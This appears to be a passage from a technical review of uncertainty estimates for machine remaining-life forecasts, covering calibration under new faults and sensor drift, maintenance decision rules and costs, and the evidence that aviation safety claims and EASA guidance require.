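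Salinas-Camus and colleagues also ran their FD001-to-FD003 test, where the new fault is fan wear, on a bidirectional LSTM that used nine sensors instead of one. The model combined dropout with a variance output and was trained on 64 engines. The RMSE rose from 33.7 to 82.9 cycles, and the coverage of the 95% bands fell from 98% to 72%. One engine lasted longer than those in training, and its predicted remaining life had not reached zero when it failed.

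The researchers describe the bands as still reasonably reliable, but don't report how wide they were. If the errors were normal and all bands equally wide, these coverage figures would imply bands of about 78 cycles either side of the forecast on FD001 and 90 on FD003. On that rough estimate, the bands widened by 15% while the errors grew two and a half times. (The study's score for the whole forecast distribution hardly changed, which is hard to believe because, with normal forecast distributions, a score that low would require an average error below 25 cycles.) In the benchmark by Basora and colleagues, the bands also failed to give a warning for the three unfamiliar N-CMAPSS engines.

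A much broader test appeared in October 2026. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, without recurrent networks. For five datasets, the test cases lay outside the training range, such as a ship sailing faster than any in the training data. The other two were turbofan engines with a new fault and an air-quality sensor in its first winter. These are averages over all seven, with errors and widths as percentages of each dataset's full range:

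| Method | Coverage, familiar | Coverage, new | RMSE, familiar | RMSE, new | Band width, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 96% | 65% | 5.2 | 22.9 | 31 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 54% | 6.1 | 30.3 | 29 |
| Ensemble of five | 96% | 60% | 5.1 | 36.2 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 4.4 | 20.9 | 56 |

A band has to be about four times as wide as the RMSE to cover 95% of normally distributed errors. By that rule, the dropout bands needed a width of about 20 on familiar cases and 90 on new ones. Their actual width on new cases was 31, so they probably did widen, but only to about a third of the necessary width.

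The ensemble's bands were also too narrow, but wider bands still tended to accompany larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. Part of that correlation may reflect how far each case lay from the training data, which a much simpler check could also measure.

The new turbofan fault degraded forecasts less than most of the other changes did. Lawal and colleagues also trained on FD001 and tested on FD003, but the typical method's error grew by a factor of only 1.4. They capped the labels at 125 cycles, which limits the error on long-lived engines and probably explains much of the difference from the LSTM test. Coverage still ranged from 53% to 99%, depending on the method. Conformal prediction with constant-width bands reached 94% coverage, but its bands were about 80 cycles wide, when the labels only go up to 125.

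### Tests with unreliable sensors

The air-quality data come closest to a test of sensor drift. A device with five gas sensors stood beside a reference instrument on an Italian road from March 2004 to April 2005. Lawal and colleagues trained on the hours before December and forecast the reference instrument's carbon monoxide readings for the remaining hours. Weather and sensor ageing changed what a given reading meant, although for each input at most 1.6% of the later values fell outside the training range.

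From December to March, the ensemble's 95% bands covered between 77% and 84% of the true values each month, compared with at least 93% for held-out hours from the earlier period. The Gaussian process did worse, at 69% to 74%. Good performance until November did not predict this drop. The test can't distinguish the effects of ageing from those of winter weather, but a machine's sensors may well be exposed to both at once.

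Obvious disturbances are easier to detect. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) used an ensemble to correct gyroscope readings. Disagreement between the ensemble's members, which measures model uncertainty, rose steadily with the strength of the disturbance and overlapped little between normal and disturbed conditions. The estimated data noise also rose but overlapped much more. This supports monitoring model uncertainty separately from data noise, at least when a disturbance visibly alters the inputs.

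### Gaussian processes as a remedy

A Gaussian process has doubt about unfamiliar readings built in. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. With one noise-free training example at distance *d*, a prior standard deviation *s* and a common choice of kernel, the standard deviation at a new input is

$$s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}.$$

The standard deviation is zero at the training example and rises towards *s* with distance, more slowly when the length *ℓ* is larger. With *s* at 40 cycles and *d* at 1, it is 32 cycles if *ℓ* is 1 and 19 cycles if *ℓ* is 2.

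*Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors* (Biggio, Wieland and colleagues, 2021) proposed deep Gaussian processes for predicting RUL. These feed the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes into another, so they can learn more complicated relations. The researchers trained on six N-CMAPSS engines and tested on three. The best version was about as accurate as a dropout network (RMSE of 7.4 cycles against 7.3) and had a much better negative log-likelihood (3.1 against 4.3).

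One test engine flew shorter and lower routes than any training engine. The deep Gaussian process gave all three test engines wide bands at first, but late in life this engine's band stayed wider than the other two. A planner would want this behaviour, but it was shown on only one engine. Biggio and colleagues give error figures only for the three engines together, so the wider band could have been a false alarm. They compared late-life widths only for the deep Gaussian process, so the result doesn't establish an advantage over dropout. The model also doesn't process sequences as an LSTM does, and they expected that extending it to capture changes over time would be difficult.

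Lawal and colleagues found that the bands depend heavily on the kernel. On the ship-turbine data, one kernel gave bands that covered every new case but were twice as wide as the full range of true values. Tuning on familiar data selected different kernels, and coverage fell to 80%. On building-heating data, the same kind of change raised coverage from 8% to 48%. An engineer can't tell from familiar data which kernel suits unfamiliar conditions, so the width of the bands in those conditions is largely the engineer's assumption.

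Results can improve when the model learns something about the new conditions. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) combined a Gaussian process with domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained under one set of conditions to suit another. Its 95% bands covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of true values in three scenarios. Engineers can use this method to prepare for a planned change of route, but not for an unexpected fault.

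### A separate check on the readings

Engineers can also leave the forecaster unchanged and add a detector that measures how closely each new window resembles the training data. If a window differs too much, the planner disregards the forecast, however narrow its band is.

A basic detector squares each scaled reading and adds up the results. Suppose an engine has 14 sensors with independent, normally distributed readings. The total averages 14 for familiar engines and exceeds 29 about 1% of the time, so 29 is a reasonable threshold. The dead temperature sensor adds more than 1.6 million to the total, so the detector catches it even if the LSTM has reached its ceiling and gives a narrow band. The detector would usually miss a drift of one standard deviation in one sensor, which raises the average total from 14 to 15 and the alarm rate from 1% to just under 2%. Such a drift could still affect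 the forecast, because wear itself may move that sensor by only a few standard deviations over an engine's life.

Lawal and colleagues tested a more refined version that combines conformal prediction with a detector, a classifier trained to tell training inputs from new ones. The method gives no finite band when too few held-out examples resemble the new case. On the five datasets with cases outside the training range, it gave no finite band 98% of the time. On the engines with the new fault, it gave none 37% of the time, and its bands covered 97% of the rest. But on concrete-strength data, it gave none for 97% of the cases, and its bands covered only two thirds of the rest. The method also needs a batch of readings from the new conditions before it can start.

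Detectors of this kind cannot identify cases where familiar readings lead to an unfamiliar outcome. *Accurate Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that sensors rarely capture a machine's whole state, so two engines with different kinds of wear can give similar readings but be in different health. Suppose that in every training engine a certain rise in temperature occurred about 60 cycles before failure, but a new fault causes the same rise 25 cycles before. The readings look ordinary, so the detector does not flag them. The band is narrow because the plausible networks all learned to forecast about 60 cycles from those readings.

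Better Bayesian inference wouldn't solve this, because even the exact posterior draws its evidence only from the training engines. An extra sensor that responds differently to the two faults might solve it. Without such a sensor, the evidence has to come from outcomes, and the outcome for remaining useful life (RUL) is known only when the machine fails, unless someone opens it earlier and measures the wear.

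## Using the band to decide on repair, replacement or inspection

Opening an engine to measure its wear costs money, and so does replacing it early or letting it fail. Some researchers therefore hold that a band is worth only what it saves by changing decisions about inspection, repair or replacement. A planner can benefit from a badly calibrated band by correcting for its faults, but even a perfectly calibrated band saves nothing if it never changes a repair date. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, propose judging forecasters by the maintenance costs that follow from their forecasts. The RMSE, by contrast, gives an error early in an engine's life, when nobody is about to replace it, the same weight as an equal error near the end.

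### Four ways to act on a band

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Replace the engine if its chance of failing before the next opportunity exceeds a set level |
| Low percentile | Plan the replacement for, say, the 1st percentile of the RUL instead of the mean |
| Shifted forecast | Subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the forecast |
| Referral | Send the engine to an inspector if its band is unusually wide |

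Suppose a planned replacement costs 10 and a failure costs 100. The crew can replace the engine now or in 10 cycles. The forecast time to failure is normally distributed with a mean of 20 cycles. A common rule sets the risk threshold at the ratio of the two costs, here 10%, because above that the expected cost of a failure exceeds the cost of replacement.

| Standard deviation (cycles) | Risk of failure within 10 cycles | 10th percentile of the RUL | Decision |
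|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.6% | 9.7 | Replace now |
| 5 | 2.3% | 13.6 | Wait |

The point forecast is the same in both rows, so the decision depends only on the band. If the correct standard deviation is 8 but the network outputs 5, the planner waits, believing the risk is 2.3% when it is 10.6%.

If the forecasts are normally distributed, a rule based on a risk threshold, a low percentile or a mean lowered by a multiple of the standard deviation can give the same decision. The risk of failure within 10 cycles exceeds 10% exactly when the 10th percentile of the forecast is below 10 cycles, and that percentile is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations.

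A planner can also correct for some overconfidence without changing the network. If every standard deviation is too small by the same factor, for example 5 where it should be 8, lowering the threshold from 10% to 2.0% gives the same decisions as correct bands would at 10%. No single threshold can correct for bands that are too narrow for some engines and too wide for others.

### Why the cost ratio is the wrong threshold

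Planners usually care about the long-run cost per cycle. If a new engine always takes the place of the old one, this is

$$R = \frac{\text{average cost per engine}}{\text{average cycles in service per engine}}.$$

Replacing every engine at 200 cycles, with no failures, costs 10/200 = 0.050 per cycle. If the planner waits longer, so that the engines serve 220 cycles on average but 5% of them fail, the average cost rises to 14.5 and the long-run cost to 0.066 per cycle. The extra life isn't worth the failures. (Kamariotis and colleagues warn against working out a ratio for each engine and averaging the ratios. Two replacements at a cost of 10, after 100 and 300 cycles, cost 0.050 per cycle, but the average of the two ratios is 0.067.)

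The cost-ratio threshold does not minimise this long-run cost because it compares only a replacement now with a possible failure in the next 10 cycles. A planner who waits postpones paying 10 for a replacement and gains only a few more cycles of service.

Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, build this into a rule that compares replacing the engine now with replacing it at the next opportunity. Let *p* be the probability of failure in the interval Δ*t* between opportunities, *c*ₚ the cost of a planned replacement and *c*_f the cost of a failure. Let *m* be the average number of cycles the engine will last if it does fail in the interval. Replacing now is cheaper when

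$$R\,\Delta t \;<\; p\,\big[\,c_f - c_p + R\,(\Delta t - m)\,\big].$$

The left side is the value of the cycles the planner gives up by replacing now, and the right side is the expected extra cost of a failure.

The simulated components in their tests last 225 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 40. With perfect forecasts and the costs above, *R* would be about 10/225, or 0.044 per cycle. Waiting 10 cycles then saves 0.44 and risks an extra 90, so the break-even risk is about 0.5%. The best fixed timetable would cost about 0.08 per cycle, which would raise the break-even risk to 0.9%. Both break-even risks are less than a tenth of the cost ratio.

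By this rule, the planner should replace the engine in the example if the standard deviation is 8 or 5, and wait only if it is below about 4. Overconfidence now affects the decision earlier in the engine's life. When the mean forecast is 28 cycles, a standard deviation of 8 gives a risk of 1.2%, which is enough to justify replacement, but a standard deviation of 5 gives practically none.

Such a low threshold makes the decision depend on the far tail of the forecast distribution, which researchers seldom check. A 95% band leaves 2.5% below its lower limit, so good coverage at that level is only weak evidence that a risk of 0.5% is estimated accurately. 100 dropout passes are also too few to estimate that risk by counting, because on average only 0.5 passes would fall that far into the tail.

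Koutas and Straub acknowledge that their rule tends to replace engines slightly too early. The rule compares only two dates, so it undervalues the option of waiting for several more rounds of readings.

### What four forecasters cost

To compare forecasters, Kamariotis and colleagues measure the excess cost over perfect forecasts:

$$M = \frac{R - R_{\text{perfect}}}{R_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

With perfect forecasts, the planner replaces every engine at the last opportunity before it would fail. An *M* of 5% means maintenance costs 5% more per cycle than it would with perfect forecasts. *M* can be calculated for any forecaster whose output the decision rule can use, including classifiers that give only the probability of failure within a set time.

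Kamariotis and colleagues first tried several rules on 2,000 simulated components, using artificial forecasts with known errors. One rule, used in many planning studies, searched the component's whole RUL distribution for the replacement date with the lowest cost per cycle. They point out that this rule wrongly treats one component's forecast as the lifetime distribution of the whole fleet. Their corrected version did somewhat better. A simple risk threshold, tuned on the simulated failures, did best at every cost ratio. The best threshold was always below the cost ratio, as expected from the argument about postponed costs.

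The excess cost fell markedly under every rule when the typical forecast error was reduced from about 40% of the remaining useful life to about 15%. But the bands also narrowed as the forecasts became more accurate, so this result does not show the value of the band on its own.

They then turned to the 100 run-to-failure records in FD001, with 80 engines for training and 20 for evaluation, and allowed a replacement every 10 cycles. The four forecasters were:

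- an LSTM classifier, which gives the probability that the engine will fail within 10 cycles;
- a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each sensor as separate evidence;
- a decision tree;
- an exponential wear curve, which a particle filter updates as readings arrive.

The LSTM did best, and the other three performed about equally. The LSTM was an ordinary network with one set of weights, so its success is evidence for recurrent networks but not for Bayesian ones. The wear curve, the only forecaster that updated a full distribution by Bayes' theorem, did worse than the LSTM.

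With a failure costing ten times as much as a planned replacement, the LSTM's excess cost was 1.62% under the plain cost-ratio threshold, and none of the 20 engines failed. The published replacement dates add up to 4,330 cycles of service, against about 4,400 for perfect forecasts on the ten-cycle schedule, a loss of about 3.5 cycles per engine. Even a perfect band could have saved only 1.6% of the cost, so this test could show only a very small benefit from a Bayesian one.

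Small differences in *M* are also easy to read too much into. With the same LSTM, the rule that uses the full RUL distribution had an excess cost of 4.76%, nearly three times as high, only because it replaced 13 of the 20 engines one step earlier. Kamariotis and colleagues conclude that 20 engines are too few for a reliable estimate.

### What a tuned threshold can hide

Tuning the threshold on the 80 training engines lowered the cost further. For most of the forecasters, the best threshold was high and almost the same whatever the cost of a failure. The high threshold compensated for the forecasters' overstating the risk. For the LSTM, with failures costing 100 times as much as planned replacements, the best threshold was 85%, so a planner would leave an engine in service even if its forecast chance of failing in the next 10 cycles was 84%.

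That saving came from the threshold, since the forecaster stayed the same. It shows how a planner can make good decisions with badly calibrated probabilities if there are enough past failures to learn the correction from.

The correction is sensitive to small changes in the threshold. None of the 80 training engines failed at a threshold of 85%, but two failed at 90%. If a failure is 100 times as expensive as a planned replacement, those two failures make the average cost per engine about three and a half times as high. A threshold set this close to the level at which engines start to fail might easily allow failures among the next 80 engines.

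Koutas and Straub used simulated components to test the danger of tuning a decision rule on few failures. With a million failures to learn from, a tuned risk threshold and a tuned version of their own rule performed equally well. With only ten, the tuned threshold could do substantially worse than the plain cost ratio. Ten components give very few distinct outcomes, so the total cost stays flat over a wide range of thresholds, then jumps when one more component fails. Within a flat range, there is no basis in the data for choosing one threshold over another. The untuned version of their rule needs only a rough estimate of the long-run cost, and dividing the cost of a replacement by the average lifetime works almost as well as more elaborate estimates. This version performed nearly as well as the tuned ones, and its performance hardly varied with the amount of data.

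They also tested the rules on FD001, using an LSTM classifier to decide when to order a spare part. Ordering too early adds storage costs, and ordering too late leaves the aircraft idle. They didn't test replacement because the LSTM forecasts FD001 so well that even an untuned rule has almost no excess cost. They repeated the test on 100 splits of the engines into groups of 80 and 20. Their untuned rule was best or close to best at all four cost ratios, and the plain threshold had the worst median at each. The tuned rules varied more from split to split.

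An untuned rule uses the forecast probabilities as they are, so it needs a more reliable forecaster, as Koutas and Straub note. This is a good practical argument for calibration, because operators of safety-critical machines have few failures to tune on and so most need probabilities that are right from the start. These tests again used an ordinary LSTM, though, and Koutas and Straub suspect that its poor calibration added to the variation in the results.

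A poor decision rule can also make maintenance expensive even when the forecast is good. In an ordering test by Kamariotis and colleagues, parts took 20 cycles to arrive. One engine would have failed at cycle 200. The rule led to ordering the part at cycle 170 and taking the engine out of service at cycle 180, because it didn't account for whether the part had arrived. The engine sat idle for ten cycles until the part came, which cost as much as the planned replacement itself.

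### Moving the forecast earlier

Della Libera, Andreoli and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, tested a shifted forecast on C-MAPSS. They trained ten networks at a time with Stein variational gradient descent, in which a repulsive term stops the networks from becoming alike. From the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the forecasts, they calculated

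$$\mu^* = \mu - k\,p_{\text{late}}\,\sigma,$$

where *p*_late is the share of training forecasts that were too late and *k* sets the strength of the correction. They used a *k* of 1. If half the training forecasts were late, a forecast of 60 cycles becomes 55 when the standard deviation is 10 and 50 when it is 20.

The results below are total penalties under the 2008 competition's scoring rule, which penalizes late predictions more than early ones. The networks were fully connected, not recurrent.

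| Subset | Stein, uncorrected | Stein, corrected | Bayes by Backprop, uncorrected | Bayes by Backprop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 334 | 318 | 435 | 369 |
| FD002 | 2,259 | 2,034 | 2,743 | 2,430 |
| FD003 | 307 | 287 | 725 | 561 |
| FD004 | 6,648 | 5,830 | 6,320 | 5,657 |

The correction lowered the penalty by 5% to 23% and also helped the convolutional networks on every subset. It didn't always make the forecasts more accurate. On FD002, the RMSE of the Stein networks rose from 18.3 to 18.6 cycles because some forecasts that had been about right were now early.

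Each comparison uses the same networks with and without the correction, so better point forecasts can't explain the gain. But shifting every forecast by a constant might have worked as well. Suppose half of the forecasts are 10 cycles late and half are 10 cycles early. Subtracting two cycles from every forecast lowers the average penalty from 1.44 to 1.37, or about 5%, without any information on which forecasts are uncertain. This reduction is as large as the improvement in the Stein networks on FD001.

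Della Libera and colleagues did not try a constant shift, which would mean subtracting the average correction over all the engines from every forecast. If this gave a higher penalty than the individual corrections, then using the widths would have reduced the penalty by more than a constant shift did.

### Planning with dropout bands

Two studies of aircraft engines report much larger savings. Both used Monte Carlo dropout on convolutional networks and tested the plans on C-MAPSS.

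Lee and Mitici (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, trained a program to schedule replacements by trial and error. Every 30 cycles, it received the estimated probability of failure within one cycle, two cycles and so on up to 30. It then chose a replacement date or left the engine alone. A failure cost 2, and a planned replacement cost slightly less than 1, with a small discount for each cycle of notice. These are the averages over 3,000 cycles of operation:

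| Strategy | Total cost | Failures | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule with the RUL distribution | 17.84 | 0.62 | 14.89 |
| Replacement at the mean forecast | 25.23 | 10.87 | 14.00 |
| Replacement after failure | 27.99 | 13.99 | 13.99 |
| Perfect knowledge of the RUL | 16.10 | 0 | 13.95 |

The learned rule cost 29% less than replacing engines at the mean forecast and prevented about 94% of the failures that still occurred under that strategy. It made about one extra replacement in every 16 and wasted an average of 12.8 cycles per engine.

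The two strategies use the same forecasting network, so the saving doesn't come from a better point forecast. But the comparison is still unfair, because nobody who wanted to avoid failures would replace engines at the mean forecast with no safety margin. About half the engines should fail before then even if the forecasts are unbiased. Here 78% did, which suggests that the forecasts used to schedule replacements tended to predict failure too late. Subtracting a fixed number of cycles from each forecast could have corrected much of that.

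Lee and Mitici did not compare the learned rule with a fixed threshold, which was an obvious rival. They describe one from earlier work by de Pater, Reijns and Mitici, in which an alarm triggers replacement as soon as the forecast drops to 44 days, and they criticise such thresholds for treating all engines alike. They also evaluated the learned rule on the same 130 engines that had supplied its training episodes, which probably overstates its performance.

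They argue against fixed risk thresholds using three engines, whose replacements the learned rule scheduled for when the estimated risk of failure had reached 11.3%, 7.3% and 1.1%. A fixed threshold of 11% would have saved the first engine but let the other two fail. A threshold of 1% would have saved the third, whose warning came late, but replaced the other two too soon. This shows that the right threshold can differ between engines. But if the probabilities had been well calibrated, engines with the same costs should have needed similar thresholds, so the learned rule may have been compensating for errors in the bands.

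In *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics*, Mitici, de Pater and colleagues (2023) planned replacements for a fleet of 50 engines over ten simulated years. Each RUL distribution came from 1,000 dropout passes through a network trained on 568 other engines. The hangar could take one engine a day. A planned replacement cost 10 units, a failure cost 50, and using a hangar slot outside the normal schedule cost an extra 10.

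For a single engine, the cheapest replacement date was usually close to the lower limit of the 99% band, so a wider band led directly to an earlier replacement. One engine had 125 cycles left, a mean forecast of 114 and a band from 83 to 144, and the cheapest date was 83 cycles away. When the same engine had 25 cycles left, its band reached down to zero and the plan was to replace it at once. The date depended on very few passes, since only the five lowest of the 1,000 lie below the lower limit of a 99% band.

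The plans changed as readings came in. At one point, an engine had a 7.7% chance of failing before its scheduled slot. The expected cost of failure was about 3.9, so paying 10 for an earlier slot wasn't worthwhile. (The paper prints this cost as 7.7, but the decision is the same.) Ten days later, the risk had risen to 26.5% and the expected cost to 13.25, and the plan moved the engine to an extra slot that day.

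Planning maintenance with the forecasts reduced total costs by 53% and replacements by 32% compared with planning by engine age alone. The average number of failures in ten years fell from about 62 to 0.003 (26 failures in 10,000 simulations). Perfect forecasts would have saved a further 14%.

These figures measure the benefit of monitoring an engine's condition with both a point forecast and a band. Mitici and colleagues did not test a plan based on a point forecast and a margin, so the band's separate contribution is unknown. Frequent updates also helped. For one engine with 55 cycles left, the lowest of the 1,000 passes forecast 62 cycles, so the whole band was too high and the recommended date fell after the failure. By about 40 cycles before the failure, newer readings had corrected the plan.

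*A dynamic predictive maintenance approach using probabilistic deep learning* uses RUL distributions from a probabilistic GRU to plan maintenance for a fleet of multi-component machines. De Pater and Mitici (2021), in *Predictive maintenance for multi-component systems of repairables with Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, used RUL distributions from a physics-based model to plan repairs of aircraft cooling units with a limited stock of spares.

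### How much of the saving comes from the band

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kamariotis and colleagues, four forecasters | The rule | Point forecast and probabilities together |
| Kamariotis and colleagues, tuned threshold | The forecaster | The threshold |
| Koutas and Straub | The forecaster | The rule |
| Della Libera and colleagues | The networks | A shift that depends on the band's width |
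| Lee and Mitici | The network | A margin, a learned rule and the full distribution |
| Mitici and colleagues | The planning method | An age-based estimate or a full sensor-based forecast |

Only the comparisons by Della Libera and colleagues and by Lee and Mitici add information from the band while keeping the point forecast the same. Neither tests a constant margin applied to every engine, so the results can't show how much of any benefit comes from knowing which engines are uncertain rather than from being more cautious with all of them.

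A rough calculation suggests how large that value might be. Suppose half of a fleet's forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 cycles and half have 15, the errors are normal, and the planner accepts a 1% chance of failure. If the bands are correct, the planner can replace the first group about 12 cycles before forecast failure and the second about 35 cycles before, an average of 23. Without the bands, the planner has to replace every engine about 31 cycles before forecast failure to keep the failure rate at 1%. Using the bands therefore adds an average of 7.5 cycles per engine, or about 4% more service life for an engine that would fail at 225 cycles.

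If the standard deviations are 8 and 12 instead, the saving is less than two cycles. These savings assume perfect bands, and an overconfident band could easily cancel them by letting one more engine fail. They are also far smaller than the 29% and 53% in the planning studies, whose baselines had no margin or no sensor data. Jet engines are so expensive that saving a few per cent may still be worthwhile.

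To measure the gain properly, researchers could run one decision rule on one network's forecasts three times:

1. with the network's own bands;
2. with bands whose width depends only on the forecast RUL, taken from past errors at that stage of life;
3. with the network's widths shuffled among engines that have similar forecasts.

They would need to tune the threshold separately each time, on engines outside the test set, so that a band doesn't do worse merely because it is badly scaled. If the network's own bands then led to the lowest long-run cost, their widths would contain useful information about individual engines. None of the planning studies has made this comparison, for recurrent networks or any others.

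### When an inspection pays

When the band is used only to choose which forecasts to refer for inspection, it doesn't set the repair date, so only the order of the widths matters. Basora and colleagues found that the errors of the remaining forecasts shrink when the least certain ones are removed, which is encouraging. But a curve of error against the share of forecasts removed leaves out the cost of the inspections.

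An inspection is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. With the costs used earlier (10 for a planned replacement, 100 for a failure and a long-run cost of 0.044 per cycle), consider three engines:

| Forecast (cycles) | Standard deviation (cycles) | Risk within 10 cycles | Decision without an inspection | Most an inspection could save now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 10.6% | Replace | 0.9 |
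| 60 | 25 | 2.3% | Replace | 2.7 |
| 60 | 10 | Almost none | Wait | Almost nothing |

For the engines due for replacement, the last column is the value of the remaining life that the planner would throw away without an inspection. The engine with 20 cycles left has the highest risk, but inspecting it makes little sense if the inspection costs more than 0.9, since the planner could replace it instead. It makes more sense to inspect the engine with a long forecast and a wide band, because it may have 60 good cycles left and the planner would replace it early only because its forecast is uncertain.

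These are upper limits because they assume that the inspection reveals the exact RUL. A real inspection measures present wear but does not reduce uncertainty about future load. Inspections should therefore help most when the network's uncertainty comes from not knowing the engine's condition. Lee and Mitici mention a method by Kim, Choi and Kim that schedules inspections by model uncertainty instead of total uncertainty. This fits the reasoning above, provided the network can separate model uncertainty from the rest.

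Kamariotis and colleagues left inspections out of their decision problem, and the rules that Koutas and Straub tested cover only replacement and ordering. Researchers could add inspection to the same framework as a third choice, with its own cost and chance of error. They could then test whether inspecting the engines with the widest bands leads to a lower long-run cost than inspecting the same number at random.

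Some random inspections would be useful in any case. A planner who inspects only engines with wide bands won't learn the condition of the others until they fail, and one of those may well have an unfamiliar fault. Opening a few engines with narrow bands each year would give the planner some earlier evidence of whether those bands are reliable.

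## Relying on the band where a failure could cost lives

A wrong band mostly wastes money if crews still carry out all their usual inspections, but it becomes dangerous when an operator drops an inspection because of it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes both situations in a corrosion example in its March 2024 machine-learning guidance. Airlines inspect airframes for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust based on what they find. A model trained on each aircraft's history, including its exposure to weather, de-icing fluids and cargo, could predict the corrosion in each area. Planners could then schedule earlier inspections for the areas with the worst predicted corrosion and later ones for the rest. Later inspections save money and reduce the risk of damage when crews open up the structure.

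The airline pays for an unnecessary inspection if the model overestimates corrosion, but an underestimate lets the damage grow until the postponed inspection. Engine bands carry the same two risks. If wide bands are used only to add inspections, even a poor band leaves the aircraft as safe as before, provided the inspectors stay as careful. But if narrow bands are also used to cancel inspections, safety depends on those bands being right.

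### How many engines a safety claim needs

Suppose an operator wants to show that fewer than one forecast in 1,000 is dangerously late, meaning that the engine would fail before the date the planner considered safe. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no late forecasts among *n* independent engines is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

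$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a rate of one in 1,000, the operator needs 2,995 engines without a late forecast. If one forecast is late, the number rises to about 4,700. A good forecaster can also fail the test by bad luck. One that is late once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one late forecast among 2,995 engines.

The tests described in earlier sections are far smaller. The last column gives the highest rate of late forecasts that a perfect result would leave plausible:

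| Test machines | Number | Rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Milling machines run to failure (Karlsson and colleagues) | 3 | 63% |
| Laboratory bearings (Nemani and colleagues) | 15 | 18% |
| N-CMAPSS test engines (Basora and colleagues) | 21 | 13% |
| All N-CMAPSS engines | 128 | 2.3% |
| All C-MAPSS test engines | 707 | 0.42% |
| Engines needed for one in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even these figures are generous, because the C-MAPSS engines come from four subsets with different faults and operating conditions. Cutting the records into more windows doesn't add independent cases.

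When the band serves as a warning, the claim covers only the engines with narrow bands, because an inspector checks the others. If a fifth of the bands are wide, the operator needs about 3,750 engines to get 2,995 with narrow bands. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the network, because the new weights make it a different model.

Keeping the inspections greatly reduces the testing that the forecaster needs. Suppose no more than one in 10,000 engines close to failure may go unnoticed, and inspectors already find 99% of them. If the forecaster also catches 99%, and its misses are independent of the inspectors' misses, the two together meet the target. About 300 such engines without a miss would be enough to show that the forecaster is that good. A forecaster that replaced the inspectors would have to meet the target alone, and showing that it does would take about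 30,000 engines without a miss.

A simulator could supply that many engines. Deng and colleagues simulated 12,000 machines for their wear model. But the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulator, which contains only the faults its designers thought of.

### Why good maintenance hides late forecasts

Real fleets can't easily fill the gap, because preventive replacement removes the failures that would test the forecasts. Suppose a maintenance crew removes an engine on schedule at cycle 150, when the network forecasts another 80 cycles but the engine would have failed after 30. The forecast is dangerously late, but nobody finds out, because the engine still works when it is removed and leaves the same record as one that really had 80 cycles left.

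If the planner replaces engines by forecast instead of by timetable, every engine that reaches its planned date without failing counts as a case without a late forecast. The operator is then already relying on the forecasts, with passengers on board, while it gathers the evidence that they can be trusted. Failures would be the most useful cases for learning what the network gets wrong, but they would be extremely rare if the planning worked. In the simulated fleet of Mitici and colleagues, 50 engines had about one failure in 3,800 years.

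Operators and workshops can collect some of this evidence in safer ways. A workshop can measure the wear in each engine it removes and compare that wear with the network's forecast, or run removed parts to failure on a test rig. An operator can also lengthen the intervals between inspections in small steps and check the engines at each step. Measured wear is weaker evidence than a failure, because someone still has to estimate how long the part would have lasted under future loads.

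Inspection equipment is much easier to test than a failure forecast. EASA explains that maintenance organisations may replace a manufacturer's prescribed inspection method with another if they verify that it is equivalent. In EASA's reading, this implicitly allows equipment that uses machine learning, as long as the organisation shows the authority that it detects damage equally well. The organisation can do so with test pieces that contain artificial defects of known size, each of which an engineer can scan in an afternoon. This method doesn't work for forecasts, because nobody can make a test piece with a known failure date 60 flights away.

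### What the European regulator asks for

EASA's guidance of March 2024 is not binding, but it indicates what the regulator expects from anyone who seeks approval for a machine-learning system. The main principle is that such a system should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. Several of its objectives bear directly on uncertainty bands. The applicant should design a system that can

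- indicate how much confidence its output deserves, based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty;
- check that its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed;
- check that its outputs stay within set performance limits;
- check that its confidence stays within a specified level.

The applicant should also make sure the results of these checks are recorded. A Bayesian band could provide the indication of confidence, but so could an ensemble or a variance-output network. The objective itself sets no standard for how closely the indication must follow the actual errors.

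The separate check on inputs makes good sense because the bands in several experiments did not widen enough under new conditions. EASA expects this check to be relatively simple for tables of sensor readings and much harder for images. Like any check on inputs, it would miss a new fault that produces familiar readings.

Proponents of Bayesian networks want the band to reveal model uncertainty while the engine is in service, whereas EASA wants the applicant to deal with it beforehand, mainly by showing that the training data cover the intended operating conditions. EASA then expects the applicant to reduce data noise as far as practical and allow for the rest conservatively. This approach is more cautious because it doesn't rely on the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. But it requires run-to-failure records from all the relevant conditions, and those are scarce.

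The guidance also warns that estimated errors are averages, and suggests looking for conditions in which the errors are unusually large. Anyone using Robinson's bands would need to do this, because the bands were too narrow for engines near failure. EASA concedes that it is still difficult to connect the probabilities in machine learning with those in a safety analysis.

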